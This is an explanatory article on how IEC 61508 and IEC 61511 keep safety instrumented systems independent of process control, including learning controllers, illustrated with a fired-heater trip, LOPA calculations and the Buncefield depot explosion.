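# Independence of safety instrumented systems from machine-learning process control

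## How control and safety divide the work in a process plant

Process plants such as oil refineries and chemical works hold flammable or toxic material at high temperature and pressure, and most rely on two automatic systems to keep it contained. The basic process control system (BPCS) keeps the process in its normal operating range by continuously reading sensors and adjusting valves and motors. The safety instrumented system (SIS) monitors a few measurements and takes no action most of the time. When one of those measurements shows a dangerous condition, the SIS brings the process to a safe state, usually by shutting equipment down.

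Engineers keep the control and safety systems separate so that whatever disables the first does not also disable the second. The international standards on the subject, IEC 61508 and IEC 61511, require this independence. They were developed when people wrote every control rule by hand. Some plants now run learning controllers, meaning process controllers or optimisers whose behaviour comes from a model trained on data, and it is not obvious how much of the older reasoning applies to them.

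The control and safety systems also have different purposes. According to *Functional safety*, a guide from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, engineers normally design control systems for flexible operation and maximum production rather than to prevent accidents, yet accidents often result from their failure.

### A fired heater and one upset

A fired heater burns fuel gas to heat a liquid flowing through tubes inside its firebox. A controller in the BPCS sets the fuel flow so that the liquid leaves at the right temperature. A separate trip in the SIS has its own flow sensor, its own logic and its own shut-off valves in the fuel line. If the flow through the tubes drops below a fixed limit, the trip closes those valves and the flame goes out. Ed Marszal, who heads the safety consultancy Kenexis, guesses that fired heaters account for about half of all the input and output points that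 SIS manufacturers sell.

The liquid moving through the tubes carries heat away from the metal. If it stops moving, the metal can overheat until a tube bursts and empties into the firebox. If the tubes hold water, a burst damages some equipment. But in a refinery hydrocracker they hold hydrogen, hydrocarbons and hydrogen sulphide at more than 1,000 pounds per square inch (about 70 bar), and a burst could easily kill people.

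If the pump feeding the heater fails, the BPCS responds first. It detects the low flow and turns the fuel valve down to minimum fire, a flame too small to harm the tubes but large enough to stay alight. Operators prefer this to a full shutdown, which is expensive. After a trip they have to purge the firebox and go through a lighting sequence, and in the meantime the product may drift off specification or a whole distillation column may need restarting. Kenexis explains that some companies put a time delay on the trip for the same reason. Tubes can usually survive without flow for many minutes, and sometimes for hours or days, but the delay is safe only if that estimate is right.

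If minimum fire does not work, perhaps because the fuel valve has stuck, the tube metal keeps heating and a high tube-skin temperature alarm sounds. An operator then has to work out what is wrong and cut the fuel or restore the flow. If the operator misses or misreads the alarm, the SIS trip closes the shut-off valves automatically.

Past that point the remaining safeguards are mechanical or human. If a closed valve downstream has trapped the liquid, the liquid boils and its pressure rises until a spring-loaded relief valve opens at a preset pressure, without any electronics. The relief valve reduces excess pressure but does little to protect a tube that heat has already weakened. Once a tube has burst, water sprays, the plant's own fire brigade, and then the public fire service can only limit the harm.

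Designers stagger the thresholds so that the safeguards act in this order. *Safety Life Cycle per IEC / ISA 61511*, a lecture by a Honeywell safety engineer (Goteti, 2020), gives the example of a pressure vessel built to withstand 5 bar. The controller holds the vessel at 3 bar, the alarm sounds at 3.5, the SIS trips at 3.75 and the relief valve opens at 4.

The heater upset can also start in the control system itself. Suppose the flow sensor in the control loop sticks and keeps reporting normal flow. Minimum fire depends on the same sensor, so it never starts, and the fault that caused the upset has also removed the first defence against it.

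### The terms, and the grades of reliability

Most of the vocabulary here comes from the first edition of IEC 61511, which the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Functional safety* (2009) reprints unchanged. It defines a protection layer as "any independent mechanism that reduces risk by control, prevention or mitigation". Analysts credit such a layer with making a hazardous event rarer or less harmful. Because a layer must be independent, minimum fire does not qualify as one against a failure of the sensor it uses.

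A safety instrumented function (SIF) is one protective action against one hazardous event. Closing the fuel valves on low tube flow is one SIF, and closing them on high fuel pressure is another. The same SIS can carry out both with one logic solver, which is the computer or relay circuit between the sensors and the valves. An event that requires a safety function to act is called a demand, so the pump failure is a demand on the low-flow trip.

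The safe state is the condition in which the process no longer threatens anyone. The heater is a fairly easy case because it is safe once the fuel is isolated and the flame is out. According to the standard, some processes are safe only while they are being controlled, so switching them off does not make them safe.

The trip works in what the standard calls demand mode. A broken trip leads to harm only if the process or the BPCS fails while the trip is broken. The useful measure of such a function is therefore its probability of failure on demand (PFD), the average probability that it fails when it is needed. The standards sort PFDs into four safety integrity levels (SILs). The bands below apply to low-demand operation, which Primatech's *Changes in the second edition of IEC 61511* (2017) gives as no more than one demand a year.

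| SIL | PFD | Risk reduction factor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10 to 100 |
| 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 100 to 1,000 |
| 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 1,000 to 10,000 |
| 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10,000 to 100,000 |

Each level is ten times stricter than the one below it. The risk reduction factor is 1 divided by the PFD. In an example from IEC (2022), the body that publishes the standards, an event would kill one person about once in ten years if nothing stopped it. A SIL 1 function with a risk reduction factor of 80 reduces the frequency to about once in 800 years but does not make the event less severe.

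A SIL applies to a whole function, from sensor through logic to valve, so an excellent logic solver cannot make up for valves that tend to jam. SIL 4 is rare in process plants. The Bureau of Indian Standards text tells designers to avoid it where they reasonably can, by changing the process or adding other layers, because such performance is hard to achieve and then maintain for decades.

Goteti's typical planning values for the other layers' probability of failure on demand are 0.1 for a control loop, 0.1 for an operator responding to an alarm and 0.01 for a relief valve. The value for a person under stress is between 0.5 and 1, which is close to no protection. The scale for safety functions therefore starts at roughly the value for an ordinary control loop.

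### Two ways to fail

A trip can fail because a part wears out, such as when a valve seizes or a transmitter drifts. These are called random hardware failures. Nobody can predict when a given valve will seize, but the rate across thousands of valves is fairly steady, so engineers can use it to calculate a probability of failure on demand (PFD).

A systematic failure comes from a fault that people build into a specification, design or procedure. Suppose an engineer sets a heater's low-flow limit for one feedstock, and the refinery later switches to another that needs more flow to keep the tubes cool. If the pump then falters, every component of the trip works as designed and a tube still bursts. Engineers can remove this fault only by changing the specification, not by replacing hardware such as the transmitter. The Bureau of Indian Standards text states that statistics cannot capture failures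 of this kind, because nobody can easily predict the events that lead to them. The standards therefore prescribe how people should specify, design, check and modify a safety function, with more rigour at higher SILs. A calculated PFD covers only the hardware, so confidence in the rest of the safety function depends on how well people do this work.

There is some evidence that the built-in faults matter more. IEC cites an HSE study of 34 incidents involving control systems, in which 44% of the primary causes were in specification, 15% in design and implementation, and 6% in installation and commissioning. Nearly two thirds of the failures were therefore present before the equipment entered service. Changes made after commissioning accounted for another 20%. The sample is small and includes only incidents serious enough to be investigated, so the finding that specification plays a large part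 is more credible than the exact percentages.

Computers made the problem worse. Mirek Generowicz, whose paper is summarised in Wolters Kluwer's *Functional Safety* (2017), recalls that early safety functions used pneumatic, hydraulic or hard-wired circuits, and engineers could work out completely how these would behave under fault. The electronic and programmable systems that arrived in the 1970s had hidden complexity and failure modes that nobody could fully list.

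Software has no parts that wear, so all its failures are systematic. A faulty program gives the same wrong output whenever the same inputs and internal state recur, and so does every copy of it. A second valve in series protects against the first one jamming, but a second computer running the same program adds no protection against an error in that program.

A trained model's errors are systematic, like those of other software. After training, the model is a file of numbers and the arithmetic that uses them. If it gives a wrong prediction for the heater at an unusual combination of feed and firing rate, it will do so each time that combination returns, until someone changes the data, the training or the model. A model that keeps learning in service is less repeatable because its numbers change from week to week, but its errors still come from the data and the update procedure, so they also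 count as systematic.

### The standards and their legal force

IEC 61508 is the generic standard for safety functions that use electrical, electronic or programmable equipment, and IEC 61511 applies the same approach to process plants. Broadly, manufacturers of safety devices follow IEC 61508, while the companies that design, assemble and operate an SIS follow IEC 61511. IEC's *Functional safety* (2017), the current text of IEC 61511's first part, covers programs in the restricted languages that plant engineers use, such as ladder diagrams, and refers developers who work in general-purpose languages to IEC 61508. A learned safety function, one whose decision depends on a trained model, would usually fall under IEC 61508.

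Both standards come from subcommittee 65A of the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). Wolters Kluwer lists HSE guidelines of 1987 and a 1996 American standard, ISA S84, among their predecessors. IEC 61508 followed in 1998, with a second edition in 2010. IEC 61511 first appeared in 2003, and its 2016 edition, amended in 2017, is still in force. Genorma's catalogue entry *IEC 61508-1 ED3* records that voting on the first part of the third edition of IEC 61508 closed on 13 November 2026 and that the revised scope includes a clarification on artificial intelligence. In *Standards Development*, the 61508 Association says it expects publication in early 2027.

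Neither standard is law. IEC calls its publications recommendations, and national regulations override IEC 61511 wherever the two conflict. The standard gets its legal force from regulators, who use it to judge whether a company has followed good practice. In Britain, HSE's *Discipline guidance* recognises IEC 61511 as "relevant good practice" for inspectors assessing whether a site complies with the law.

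In the United States, the rule on process safety management obliges employers to document that their equipment meets "recognized and generally accepted good engineering practices". OSHA (2000), the federal workplace regulator, told the society behind S84 that the standard counts as such practice for an SIS, but is not the only possible benchmark. In the same letter, OSHA warned that an employer not covered by the rule could still breach the general duty to protect workers if its SIS fell short of S84 and the shortfall could seriously harm employees. OSHA later extended its recognition to the 2004 American version of IEC 61511, according to Control Global's *OSHA endorses ISA-84 standards*. Employers may choose other documents, and OSHA (2016) guidance directs inspectors to accept widely adopted codes where they fit and to assess for themselves whether a company's internal procedures are good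 enough.

After an explosion killed five workers at a Formosa Plastics plant in Illinois in April 2004, OSHA cited the company for failing to document that its programmable controllers and distributed control systems met good practice, and named S84 as the example. Control Global's *ANSI/ISA standard affects existing SISs* quotes the citation, which covered equipment the company had installed before 1997. OSHA did not allege in the citation that the controllers had caused the explosion.

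### A written control law and a trained model

All of this assumes that someone first writes down what a safety function should do. The Bureau of Indian Standards text calls for a specification that includes the trip points, the response time, the safe state and the relationship between inputs and outputs, and it defines validation as showing that the installed system meets that specification in all respects. A written control law suits this well. The heater's trip is a single comparison, and its ordinary fuel controller is a short formula that an engineer chose for stated reasons and a colleague can check line by line. Nobody writes out a trained model's behaviour this way. Engineers choose the data, the form of the model and a score to maximise, and an optimisation procedure finds the millions of numbers that determine how the model responds to each input. The engineers can specify a goal,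 such as an outlet temperature within a few degrees of target, and impose limits, such as a maximum fuel flow. But they do not have a complete description, written beforehand, of what the model should do for every combination of readings, because people often turn to training when they cannot write one. Tests can show how the model behaves in the cases that someone thought to try, but there is no document to compare its behaviour with in the cases in between.

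## What IEC 61508 and IEC 61511 require on separation

Under clause 11.2.4 of the 2016 edition of IEC 61511-1, a company that does not intend to qualify its BPCS to the standard must keep the SIS separate from the BPCS, but only "to the extent that the safety integrity of the SIS is not compromised". Ed Marszal of Kenexis, who sits on the committees that write the standard, admits that the committee is already backpedalling with that qualification.

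Under the clause, the test for separation is whether a failure of the BPCS could stop a safety function from working as reliably as its SIL requires. The clause sets no minimum distance between cabinets and does not ban shared equipment. On the fired heater, the fuel controller and the low-flow trip may stand in the same room and exchange readings. They may even share a device if the company can show that no controller failure would keep the trip from closing the shut-off valves.

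Most of the data flows from the SIS to the BPCS, so operators can see the state of the trips on their ordinary screens. Kenexis names two items that routinely travel the other way: a bypass, which suspends a trip during testing or repair, and a reset, which lets the equipment start again after a shutdown. An unintended bypass leaves the heater without its trip, so designers must ensure a faulty BPCS cannot send one.

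### Qualifying the controller instead

To qualify a BPCS, a company would have to design, test, document and maintain the whole control system as if it were an SIS. The main obstacle is how often people change it. The Bureau of Indian Standards text requires a company to document, review and approve every change to an SIS other than a like-for-like replacement. On the heater, operators move the outlet temperature set point when the feed changes, and engineers retune the fuel loop or add a calculation. Kenexis expects that a company that qualified its BPCS would need approval and paperwork for every new set point, which generally makes a plant "unrunnable". Marszal knows of companies that have combined the BPCS and SIS, but sees almost no reason to do it.

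A learning controller would be even harder to qualify. Each retraining replaces the model's parameters and so would count as a modification. Engineers would then have to validate the new model against a specification of its behaviour, which they usually don't have. In practice, a company that installs a learning controller will leave it unqualified and rely on separation, as it would with a conventional controller.

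### Limits on relying on an unqualified controller

If the BPCS is left unqualified, analysts estimating how often its failure would start an accident sequence may not assume fewer than 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour (clause 8.2.2). That is about one failure in eleven years, which most companies round to one in ten years. An analyst may not simply assume, for example, that the heater's flow loop will fail only once in fifty years.

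The figure comes from the SIL scale. The bands given earlier apply to functions that act only on demand. For functions in constant use, the standard bases SILs on the frequency of dangerous failures, and SIL 1 covers 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ failures per hour. Kenexis explains that a company that assumed a lower figure for its flow loop would be claiming SIL 1 performance without having done the work SIL 1 requires. A company that needs a lower figure can designate that loop as a safety-critical controller and design it to a SIL, leaving the rest of the BPCS as it is.

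According to Marszal, engineers complain about this limit more than about any other clause, and he agrees that it is pessimistic. It implies that a very small plant with 100 control loops would have about ten loop failures a year, but few plants have nearly that many. Marszal still accepts the figure because companies supervise control loops loosely. Operators can switch a loop to manual, and engineers can often alter one, without a formal change-management procedure, and hardware failure statistics don't include the mistakes that follow.

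Clause 8.2.2 limits how low a failure rate analysts may assume, but it is not evidence that a particular controller fails as rarely as once in ten years. Companies usually write a generic value of 0.1 a year into their procedures without examining individual loops. That value looks cautious because conventional loops have a long record. A learning controller that has run for a year or two has no comparable record, and if its model caused dangerous upsets more often than once in ten years, analysts would have to use the higher rate.

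The BPCS can also protect the plant, for example by turning the heater down to minimum fire. Clause 9.3.2 caps the credit for this at a risk reduction factor of 10 (a PFD of 0.1). Companies apply the cap in a layer of protection analysis (LOPA), a calculation that multiplies the frequency of an initiating event by the failure probabilities of the protection layers. If the heater's pump fails once in ten years, minimum fire can reduce the frequency of dangerous overheating to once in a hundred years at best.

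To claim even a factor of 10, the company must design the minimum-fire function for this purpose, document it, test it at suitable intervals, protect it from tampering and control changes to it. Kenexis concedes that record-keeping for such functions has been "hit or miss". In January 2025 the American committee was working on a standard, ISA-84.91.03, that would require companies to document and test every instrumented layer they take credit for, though less strictly than a SIF.

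### Counting the controller twice

The BPCS could be involved at three points in the sequence that leads to a burst tube: its flow loop may fail and start the upset, it displays the high tube-skin temperature alarm, and it carries out minimum fire. Under clause 9.3.4, a company may take credit for one protection layer in the BPCS if a BPCS failure starts the sequence, or two if something else does.

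If the flow loop fails, analysts may count either the operator's response to the alarm or minimum fire, but not both. They must choose the alarm response, because minimum fire uses the failed sensor. If the pump fails instead, the BPCS has no part in the failure, because operators start and stop the pump with a field switch. Analysts may then count both layers, which together reduce the frequency by a factor of up to 100.

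Strict independence would allow only one role for the BPCS in each sequence, and the committee considered that too restrictive. Marszal has defended the compromise since the 1990s with fault trees, which trace the combinations of component failures that lead to an accident. If two layers share only the processor and have separate sensors, input and output cards, and final devices, they can still achieve a combined factor of 100, but not 1,000, because the processor alone fails too often.

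Some regulators allow less credit for the BPCS. The US Department of Energy's *FAQs for DOE-STD-1195-2011* (2015), on safety systems at nuclear facilities, allows a site to credit the BPCS as at most one protection layer, regardless of the number of safety loops, and generally not at all for functions classed as safety significant. The site must also maintain and test the credited function and set a formal limit on operating without it. For the heater's pump failure, this would remove one factor of ten, so the low-flow trip might need to be one SIL higher.

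Two roles count separately only if they are independent enough of the initiating event and of each other to support the claimed risk reduction. Clause 9.3.5 leaves the details to judgement, but a note to it suggests examining items such as processors, input and output modules, field devices, networks, program databases, engineering tools and operator screens. Kenexis recommends sharing nothing except the processor. On the heater, the flow transmitter and the tube-skin temperature sensors should therefore not connect to the same input card, since one failed circuit could cause the loss of both readings.

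A second note to clause 9.3.5 rules out counting a backup controller as independent, although suppliers often describe a control system that has one as redundant. In a hot standby arrangement, the backup takes over only when diagnostics find a fault in the primary, so it never takes over if they miss the fault. The two controllers also run the same embedded software and share a backplane and the mechanism that transfers control. In a redundant safety controller, several processors do the same work all the time and the system compares their results before acting. Marszal doubts that anyone could do this for ordinary control loops, which recalculate a continuously varying output on every cycle.

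Hot standby protects a learning controller even less, because both computers would run the same trained model and the diagnostics would not flag its wrong predictions as faults.

Clause 9.4 extends the question from the BPCS to all the protection layers. The company must assess whether one cause could disable several layers, or a layer and the BPCS together, and must show that this is unlikely enough for the risk reduction it claims. The assessment must consider independence, diversity of equipment, physical separation and common causes, and can usually be qualitative. Separate equipment can still fail from a common cause. If the heater's control loop and its trip measure flow through separate connections on the same pipe, one deposit can block both. The same material might also block a relief valve. If one switch bypasses several devices, one careless operator can disable them all.

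The Bureau of Indian Standards text warns that analysts may be unable to identify common causes during the initial risk analysis because the protection design is not yet finished. They then have to revisit the SIL once it is. Many companies hold a separate review after the LOPA, in which a smaller group of instrument specialists checks that each credited layer deserves its credit.

### Other functions inside the safety system

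Clause 11.2.2 covers an SIS that also does work unrelated to safety. On the heater, engineers commonly fit switches that show whether each fuel shut-off valve is open or closed, and program the SIS logic solver to raise an alarm if a valve's position does not match the command. This alarm is not part of the trip. If a fault in it could disable the trip, the company must treat the alarm's hardware and software as part of the SIS and apply the highest SIL of any function they could affect. Designers try to avoid this by keeping the alarm's wiring and program separate from the trip's.

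Under the Bureau of Indian Standards text, the extra function is separate enough if neither its failure nor an engineer's access to its program can cause a dangerous failure of the safety function. Access matters because someone who opens the program to adjust an alarm could alter the trip by mistake. The same clause would apply to a learned model. A company that wanted to run a valve-wear prediction model on the SIS logic solver would have to prove that the model cannot interfere with the trip, or qualify the model at the trip's SIL.

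A related rule, clause 11.2.3, applies when safety functions of different SILs share equipment. Nearly every SIF on a fired heater closes the same fuel valves. In an example from Kenexis, the trip on low fuel pressure needs SIL 1, the trip on high fuel pressure SIL 2 and the trip on low air flow SIL 3, so the shared valves have to meet the requirements for SIL 3, the highest of the three.

### A manual shutdown outside the logic solver

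Clause 11.2.8 requires a manual way of operating the final elements, such as an emergency stop button, that is independent of the logic solver. Final elements are the devices that act on the process, such as the heater's fuel shut-off valves. The company can opt out by saying so in the safety requirements specification, which sets out what each safety function must do. The clause does not require the company to give a reason.

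The requirement dates from the American standard of 1996. Kenexis traces it to a story told by Vic Maggioli, a DuPont engineer who chaired the committee for many years. In the 1980s, a blocked toilet overflowed on the floor above a chemical plant's control cabinets. Water dripped into an early programmable controller and switched on all its outputs, which held every SIS valve in its dangerous position just as the BPCS began to malfunction. The engineers had no switch to bypass the controller, so they tore out wires until the valves lost power and moved to their safe positions. Marszal warns that the story has probably been embellished over several hundred retellings.

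The most thorough solution is a switch in the wiring between the logic solver and each valve. Turning it cuts power to that valve, and a second contact signals the logic solver, which can then bring the rest of the equipment to a safe state. This is expensive, especially when the control room is a mile or more from the process. A single switch on the power supply to all the outputs costs only a dollar or two, but it shuts down the entire plant, and someone has to be willing to walk to the cabinet during an emergency. Many companies instead use a button wired to the logic solver or an icon on the BPCS screen. Neither is independent of the logic solver, so both depend on the opt-out.

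For the heater, Marszal suggests that an operator could close the ordinary fuel control valve from the BPCS if the shut-off valves failed to close, and a company can comply by documenting this. But this fallback depends on the BPCS, from which the SIS is supposed to be independent. It works if only the SIS has failed, but not if the upset began because the BPCS froze or the fuel control valve jammed open. A company that relies on it should therefore check each accident sequence caused by the BPCS, including any in which a learning controller is driving the fuel valve.

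The 2016 wording still applies, but Marszal expects the next edition to drop the words about independence from the logic solver and do little more than suggest that companies consider a manual switch. The argument is that a modern logic solver certified for SIL 3 would detect a fault like Maggioli's and shut the plant down by itself. This is persuasive for hardware faults but weaker for errors in the safety program, because a logic solver that correctly carries out a wrong instruction has no fault to detect. A switch in the wiring would still close the valves in that case. American boiler codes may continue to require an independent switch whatever IEC decides.

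### Sharing a sensor or a valve

Clause 11.2.9 of the Bureau of Indian Standards text requires designers to consider every way in which the SIS depends on the BPCS or on other protection layers. Clause 11.2.10 forbids using one device for both control and safety where a failure of the device would upset the process and so create a demand on the safety function, unless an analysis has confirmed that the overall risk is acceptable.

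If the control loop and the trip share the heater's flow transmitter and it sticks at a normal reading, neither responds when the flow falls. The same failure creates the demand on the trip and prevents the trip from acting, so the tubes overheat about as often as the transmitter sticks during low flow. A shared fuel valve is just as dangerous, because if it jams open, the heater overfires and the trip cannot shut off the fuel.

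The SIS and the BPCS can share some devices with little harm. Suppose the SIS uses a stack analyser to detect unburnt fuel, and the BPCS only displays its reading. The prohibition does not apply because a failure of the analyser does not upset the heater, but the company still has to show that a fault in the BPCS cannot corrupt the signal to the SIS. Sharing can also help. If the trip has its own flow transmitter and sends a copy of the reading to the BPCS through an isolator, the BPCS can compare it with the reading from its own transmitter and warn the operators when the two disagree.

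Kenexis summarizes the 2016 rule on shared devices as a ban unless the company really wants to share them. It advises justifying any such arrangement numerically with a fault tree. A second transmitter costs little compared with the consequences of a burst tube in a hydrocracker, so a company seems to have little reason to do that work for a sensor. The temptation to share large shut-off valves is easier to understand.

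Readers without the 2016 edition can consult the 2003 text in the Bureau of Indian Standards reprint, but some rules have changed since then.

| Subject | 2016 edition | 2003 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest failure rate that analysts may assume for a BPCS | 10⁻⁵ per hour (8.2.2) | The same (8.2.2) |
| Largest risk reduction factor for a BPCS layer | 10 or less (9.3.2) | Below 10 (9.4.2) |
| BPCS roles in one accident sequence | Two at most (9.3.4) | No limit stated |
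| Hot standby controller | Not independent (9.3.5) | Not mentioned |
| Common cause assessment | 9.4 | Much the same (9.5) |
| System that designers must make separate | The SIS (11.2.4) | The BPCS (11.2.4) |

The last row shows a change in who is responsible for separation. The 2003 separation rule described how to design the BPCS, which is often the work of people who know little about IEC 61511. The 2016 edition instead requires the designers of the SIS to make it independent of whatever control system the plant has. If the plant later replaces a conventional controller with a learning one, those designers need to consider whether the SIS is still independent of it.

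### The parallel rules in IEC 61508

IEC 61508 is generic, so it refers to the "equipment under control" where IEC 61511 refers to the process. Clause 7.5.2.4 of Part 1 of IEC 61508 sets conditions under which a company need not treat that equipment's control system as safety-related. Omron, an automation equipment maker, reproduces a summary that IEC published in 2005, when the first edition was in force.

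The summary lists four conditions. The company must allow for a dangerous failure rate above 10⁻⁵ per hour for the control system, demonstrate that the system achieves that rate, determine all its reasonably foreseeable dangerous failure modes, and keep it separate and independent from every safety-related system.

IEC 61508's conditions on failure rate and separation resemble the rules in IEC 61511, but its other two conditions are stricter. Under clause 8.2.2 of IEC 61511, analysts can take a rate of 0.1 failures a year from a company table, whereas IEC 61508 requires some demonstration that the figure is true of the specific control system. Maintenance records might be enough to show this for the heater's conventional flow loop.

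Listing the failure modes is also manageable for a conventional loop. The transmitter can read high, read low or stick, the valve can jam open or closed, and the controller can stop or send a wrong output. An analyst can work out how each failure affects the heater. With a learning controller, the hardware fails in the same ways, but the model can also send a plausible wrong output for a combination of readings that nobody thought to test. An analyst can cover this without understanding the model by cautiously assuming that it may send any output at any time, and then checking that the SIS copes. This only works if the SIS can cope with every output, including sequences of outputs that no human operator or conventional controller would produce.

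### Four ways to arrange the two systems

Neither IEC 61508 nor IEC 61511 prescribes how to connect the computers of the control and safety systems. The 61508 Association's *Integrated and Separate* (2017) distinguishes four arrangements, which differ mainly in how much the two systems share.

| Architecture | Logic solvers | Connection | Engineering workstation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air-gapped | Separate, often from different suppliers | None | Separate |
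| Interfaced | Separate | Simple data link, such as a serial cable | Separate |
| Integrated | Separate | Shared network | Separate or shared |
| Common | One for both, sometimes with separate processors | Inside the same controller | Usually shared |

An engineering workstation is the computer engineers use to write and load the programs. With an air gap, nobody can reach the heater's trip through the control network, but operators cannot see the trip's state on their ordinary screens. A serial link lets operators see it with little added risk, because its simple protocols usually cannot pass traffic on to other networks. In an integrated system, the trip still has its own logic solver and input and output modules, but they share a network with the BPCS. In a common system, one controller both regulates the fuel and trips the heater.

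In 2017, the association regarded air gaps as a legacy concept. It found that integrated systems were increasingly common, but that few plants had put control and safety in the same logic solver. It also noted that suppliers of all four arrangements can show third-party certificates to IEC 61508, so a plant cannot choose among them by certification alone.

### The dispute over integration

Much of the appeal of integration is lower cost and convenience. A plant that buys both systems from one supplier needs only one set of spare parts, one training course and one programming tool. Its engineers also do not have to build and maintain a link between two products that were not designed to work together. Better communication improves diagnostics too, because the BPCS can compare its readings with those of the SIS. The association also lists greater diagnostic coverage as a possible benefit of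 common systems.

Safety is also an argument for integrated systems. When a plant buys its control and safety systems from two suppliers, different teams have designed them, which gives some assurance that they do not share faults. This assurance is only implicit, because nobody has necessarily looked for shared faults. A supplier of an integrated system has to address them explicitly, typically by using different hardware and software for the control and safety parts, and an outside body then certifies the result.

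However, the certificate covers only the product, and many of the dangers come from how people use it. The same engineer may design, program and maintain both the heater's fuel control and its trip, so one misunderstanding can cause errors in both. The association recommends separate teams, documents and test procedures for the SIS, though these reduce the savings that made integration attractive.

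Changes are another difficulty, because engineers alter a BPCS far more often than an SIS. If the logic solvers are separate, engineers can lock the SIS cabinet and leave it alone. In a common system, the control and safety programs may run on the same processor. Software tools keep the two apart, but the association concedes that their independence is harder to demonstrate. The rule in clause 11.2.2 then applies to the whole controller, because the company has to show that no part of the control program can disable the trip.

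Security also gets worse as integration increases. Designers usually divide a plant's network into zones separated by firewalls. An integrated system can keep the SIS in its own zone, but a common system puts control and safety in the same one. A shared workstation links the zones even where the logic solvers are separate, so whoever controls that computer may be able to reprogram both systems. Kenexis, discussing clause 11.7.3, points out that plants using a general-purpose programmable controller as their SIS logic solver are not allowed to keep a maintenance or engineering interface connected while the process is running.

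The association compares the four arrangements by their design features and gives no accident or failure data, so its comparison cannot show that one is safer in service. But its reasoning supports some degrees of integration more than others. Separate logic solvers on a shared network keep most of the practical benefits of separation, and the remaining risks have known remedies, such as firewalls and a workstation reserved for the SIS. Putting the control and safety functions in one logic solver saves somewhat more equipment, but the company then has to prove that the two are independent, which would have been fairly obvious with separate logic solvers.

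A learning controller strengthens the case for the reserved workstation. Engineers who retrain a model have to load the new version into the control system, perhaps every few weeks, and some of them may be data specialists with no background in functional safety. If they do this from a computer that can also change the heater's low-flow limit, only passwords and access settings prevent them from altering the trip during a routine model update.

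## How independence is calculated and how shared causes undo it

A company that credits several protection layers usually justifies them with a LOPA. With two layers, the calculation is:

accident frequency = initiating event frequency × PFD of layer 1 × PFD of layer 2

Most initiating frequencies come from equipment failure rates. When a person's error starts the sequence, the analyst multiplies how often they do the task by the chance of an error each time. In an example from the Process Safety Leadership Group's *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites*, written by British industry, unions and regulators, a weekly task with a 1% chance of error produces 0.52 errors a year.

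The multiplication is a shortcut. For the accident to happen, the initiating event must occur, layer 1 must fail and layer 2 must fail as well, so the exact frequency is:

initiating event frequency × P(layer 1 fails, given the initiating event) × P(layer 2 fails, given the initiating event and the failure of layer 1)

Analysts seldom know these conditional probabilities, so they substitute ordinary PFDs, which describe a device's average performance regardless of what else is happening in the plant. The substitution is correct only if a layer is no more likely to fail after the earlier failures than at any other time.

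The Process Safety Leadership Group calls independence "a key simplifying feature of LOPA". In the simplest form of the method, a layer that shares any component with another layer or with the initiating event gets no separate credit.

### The heater in numbers

The PFD of a trip depends mainly on faults that stay hidden. A shut-off valve that has seized open gives no sign of it while the heater runs normally, so engineers discover the fault only when they test the valve or when the heater needs it. Let λ be the rate of these dangerous undetected failures and T the time between tests. Just after a test the trip almost certainly works. The chance that it has failed then rises in nearly a straight line, reaching about λT just before the next test, so the average over the interval is:

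PFD = λT / 2

If the heater's low-flow trip has one dangerous undetected failure per million hours and engineers test it every year (8,760 hours), its PFD is 0.0044, which is in the SIL 2 band.

The formula holds if λT is small and if each test finds every fault and leaves the trip working. The 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations and use of IEC 61508-6* (2024), a workshop on the standard's simplified formulas, also covers imperfect tests. If the yearly test finds only 90% of hidden faults and the rest remain until an overhaul after ten years, the PFD is 0.0083, nearly twice as high as with perfect tests.

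Now suppose the heater's flow loop fails once in ten years by closing its valve, and the liquid trapped in the tubes starts to boil. The low-flow trip should put out the flame. If it doesn't, the relief valve, with a PFD of 0.01, should release the pressure before a tube bursts. (It earns this credit only if it opens before the heat has weakened the metal.) The LOPA gives:

0.1 × 0.0044 × 0.01 = 4.4 × 10⁻⁶ bursts a year, or one in about 230,000 years

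But a single cause may disable both the loop and the trip, such as a deposit that blocks their connections to the same pipe. If 5% of the loop's failures also disable the trip, the probability that the trip fails when the loop has failed is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.0044, or 0.054. The frequency of bursts rises about twelvefold, to 5.4 × 10⁻⁵ a year. If a burst would kill one person, the Process Safety Leadership Group's risk matrix for fuel tanks would class the lower frequency as broadly acceptable. The higher one would be tolerable only if the company had reduced the risk as far as reasonably practicable.

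Cutting the trip's own failure rate tenfold, which would put it in the SIL 3 band, would lower the result only from 5.4 × 10⁻⁵ to 5.0 × 10⁻⁵, because nearly all the remaining risk comes from the shared cause. To keep the true frequency within twice the LOPA figure, the company would need to be confident that no more than about one loop failure in 230 disables the trip. A loop that fails once in ten years would take 2,300 years to fail 230 times, so the company has to base its case for independence on the design rather than on failure records.

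### The Buncefield explosion

In December 2005, two separate devices failed together at the Buncefield oil depot, north-west of London. The Competent Authority's *Buncefield* gives the findings of the investigation by two regulators, HSE and the Environment Agency.

Tank 912 could hold 6 million litres. An automatic gauge displayed its level in the control room and triggered three alarms as the level rose. An independent high-level switch, set above the highest of these alarms, should have closed the pipeline valves and sounded a final alarm.

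Petrol began flowing into the tank at 18:50 on 10 December. At 03:05 the next morning the gauge stuck, so the display showed a constant level while the tank kept filling. The three alarms used the same reading, so none of them sounded. Supervisors normally relied on those alarms to know when to act. The petrol reached the switch, which did not respond, and at 05:37 it started spilling from vents in the roof. In the still air, the vapour formed a cloud about 360 metres across. Someone pressed the fire alarm at 06:01, which started a firewater pump, and a spark from the pump probably ignited the cloud. By then more than 250,000 litres had escaped. The explosion injured over 40 people but killed no one, and the fire burned for five days.

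The gauge had stuck 14 times since the tank returned to service on 31 August. Supervisors sometimes freed it by raising it to its highest position and letting it settle. At other times they called in the maintenance contractor, Motherwell Control Systems, which never found out why it stuck. None of the 14 failures appeared in the electronic defect log, and the operations manager did not know how often the gauge stuck.

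The switch had a lever for testing. Raising it set off the alarm circuit as if the tank were full, and a padlock was supposed to hold it level afterwards. If the lever dropped below level, the switch stopped working. Motherwell, which had also supplied and installed the switch, thought the padlock was only there to prevent tampering and left it off. TAV Engineering, which made the switch, had not explained what the padlock was for.

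The λT/2 formula applies only if each test restores the trip to working order, so it cannot describe a device like this switch, which every test could leave disabled. The test records would have shown no fault, because the alarm circuit worked each time someone raised the lever. A LOPA might have given the switch a PFD of 0.01, although its probability of failure on the night of the explosion was 1.

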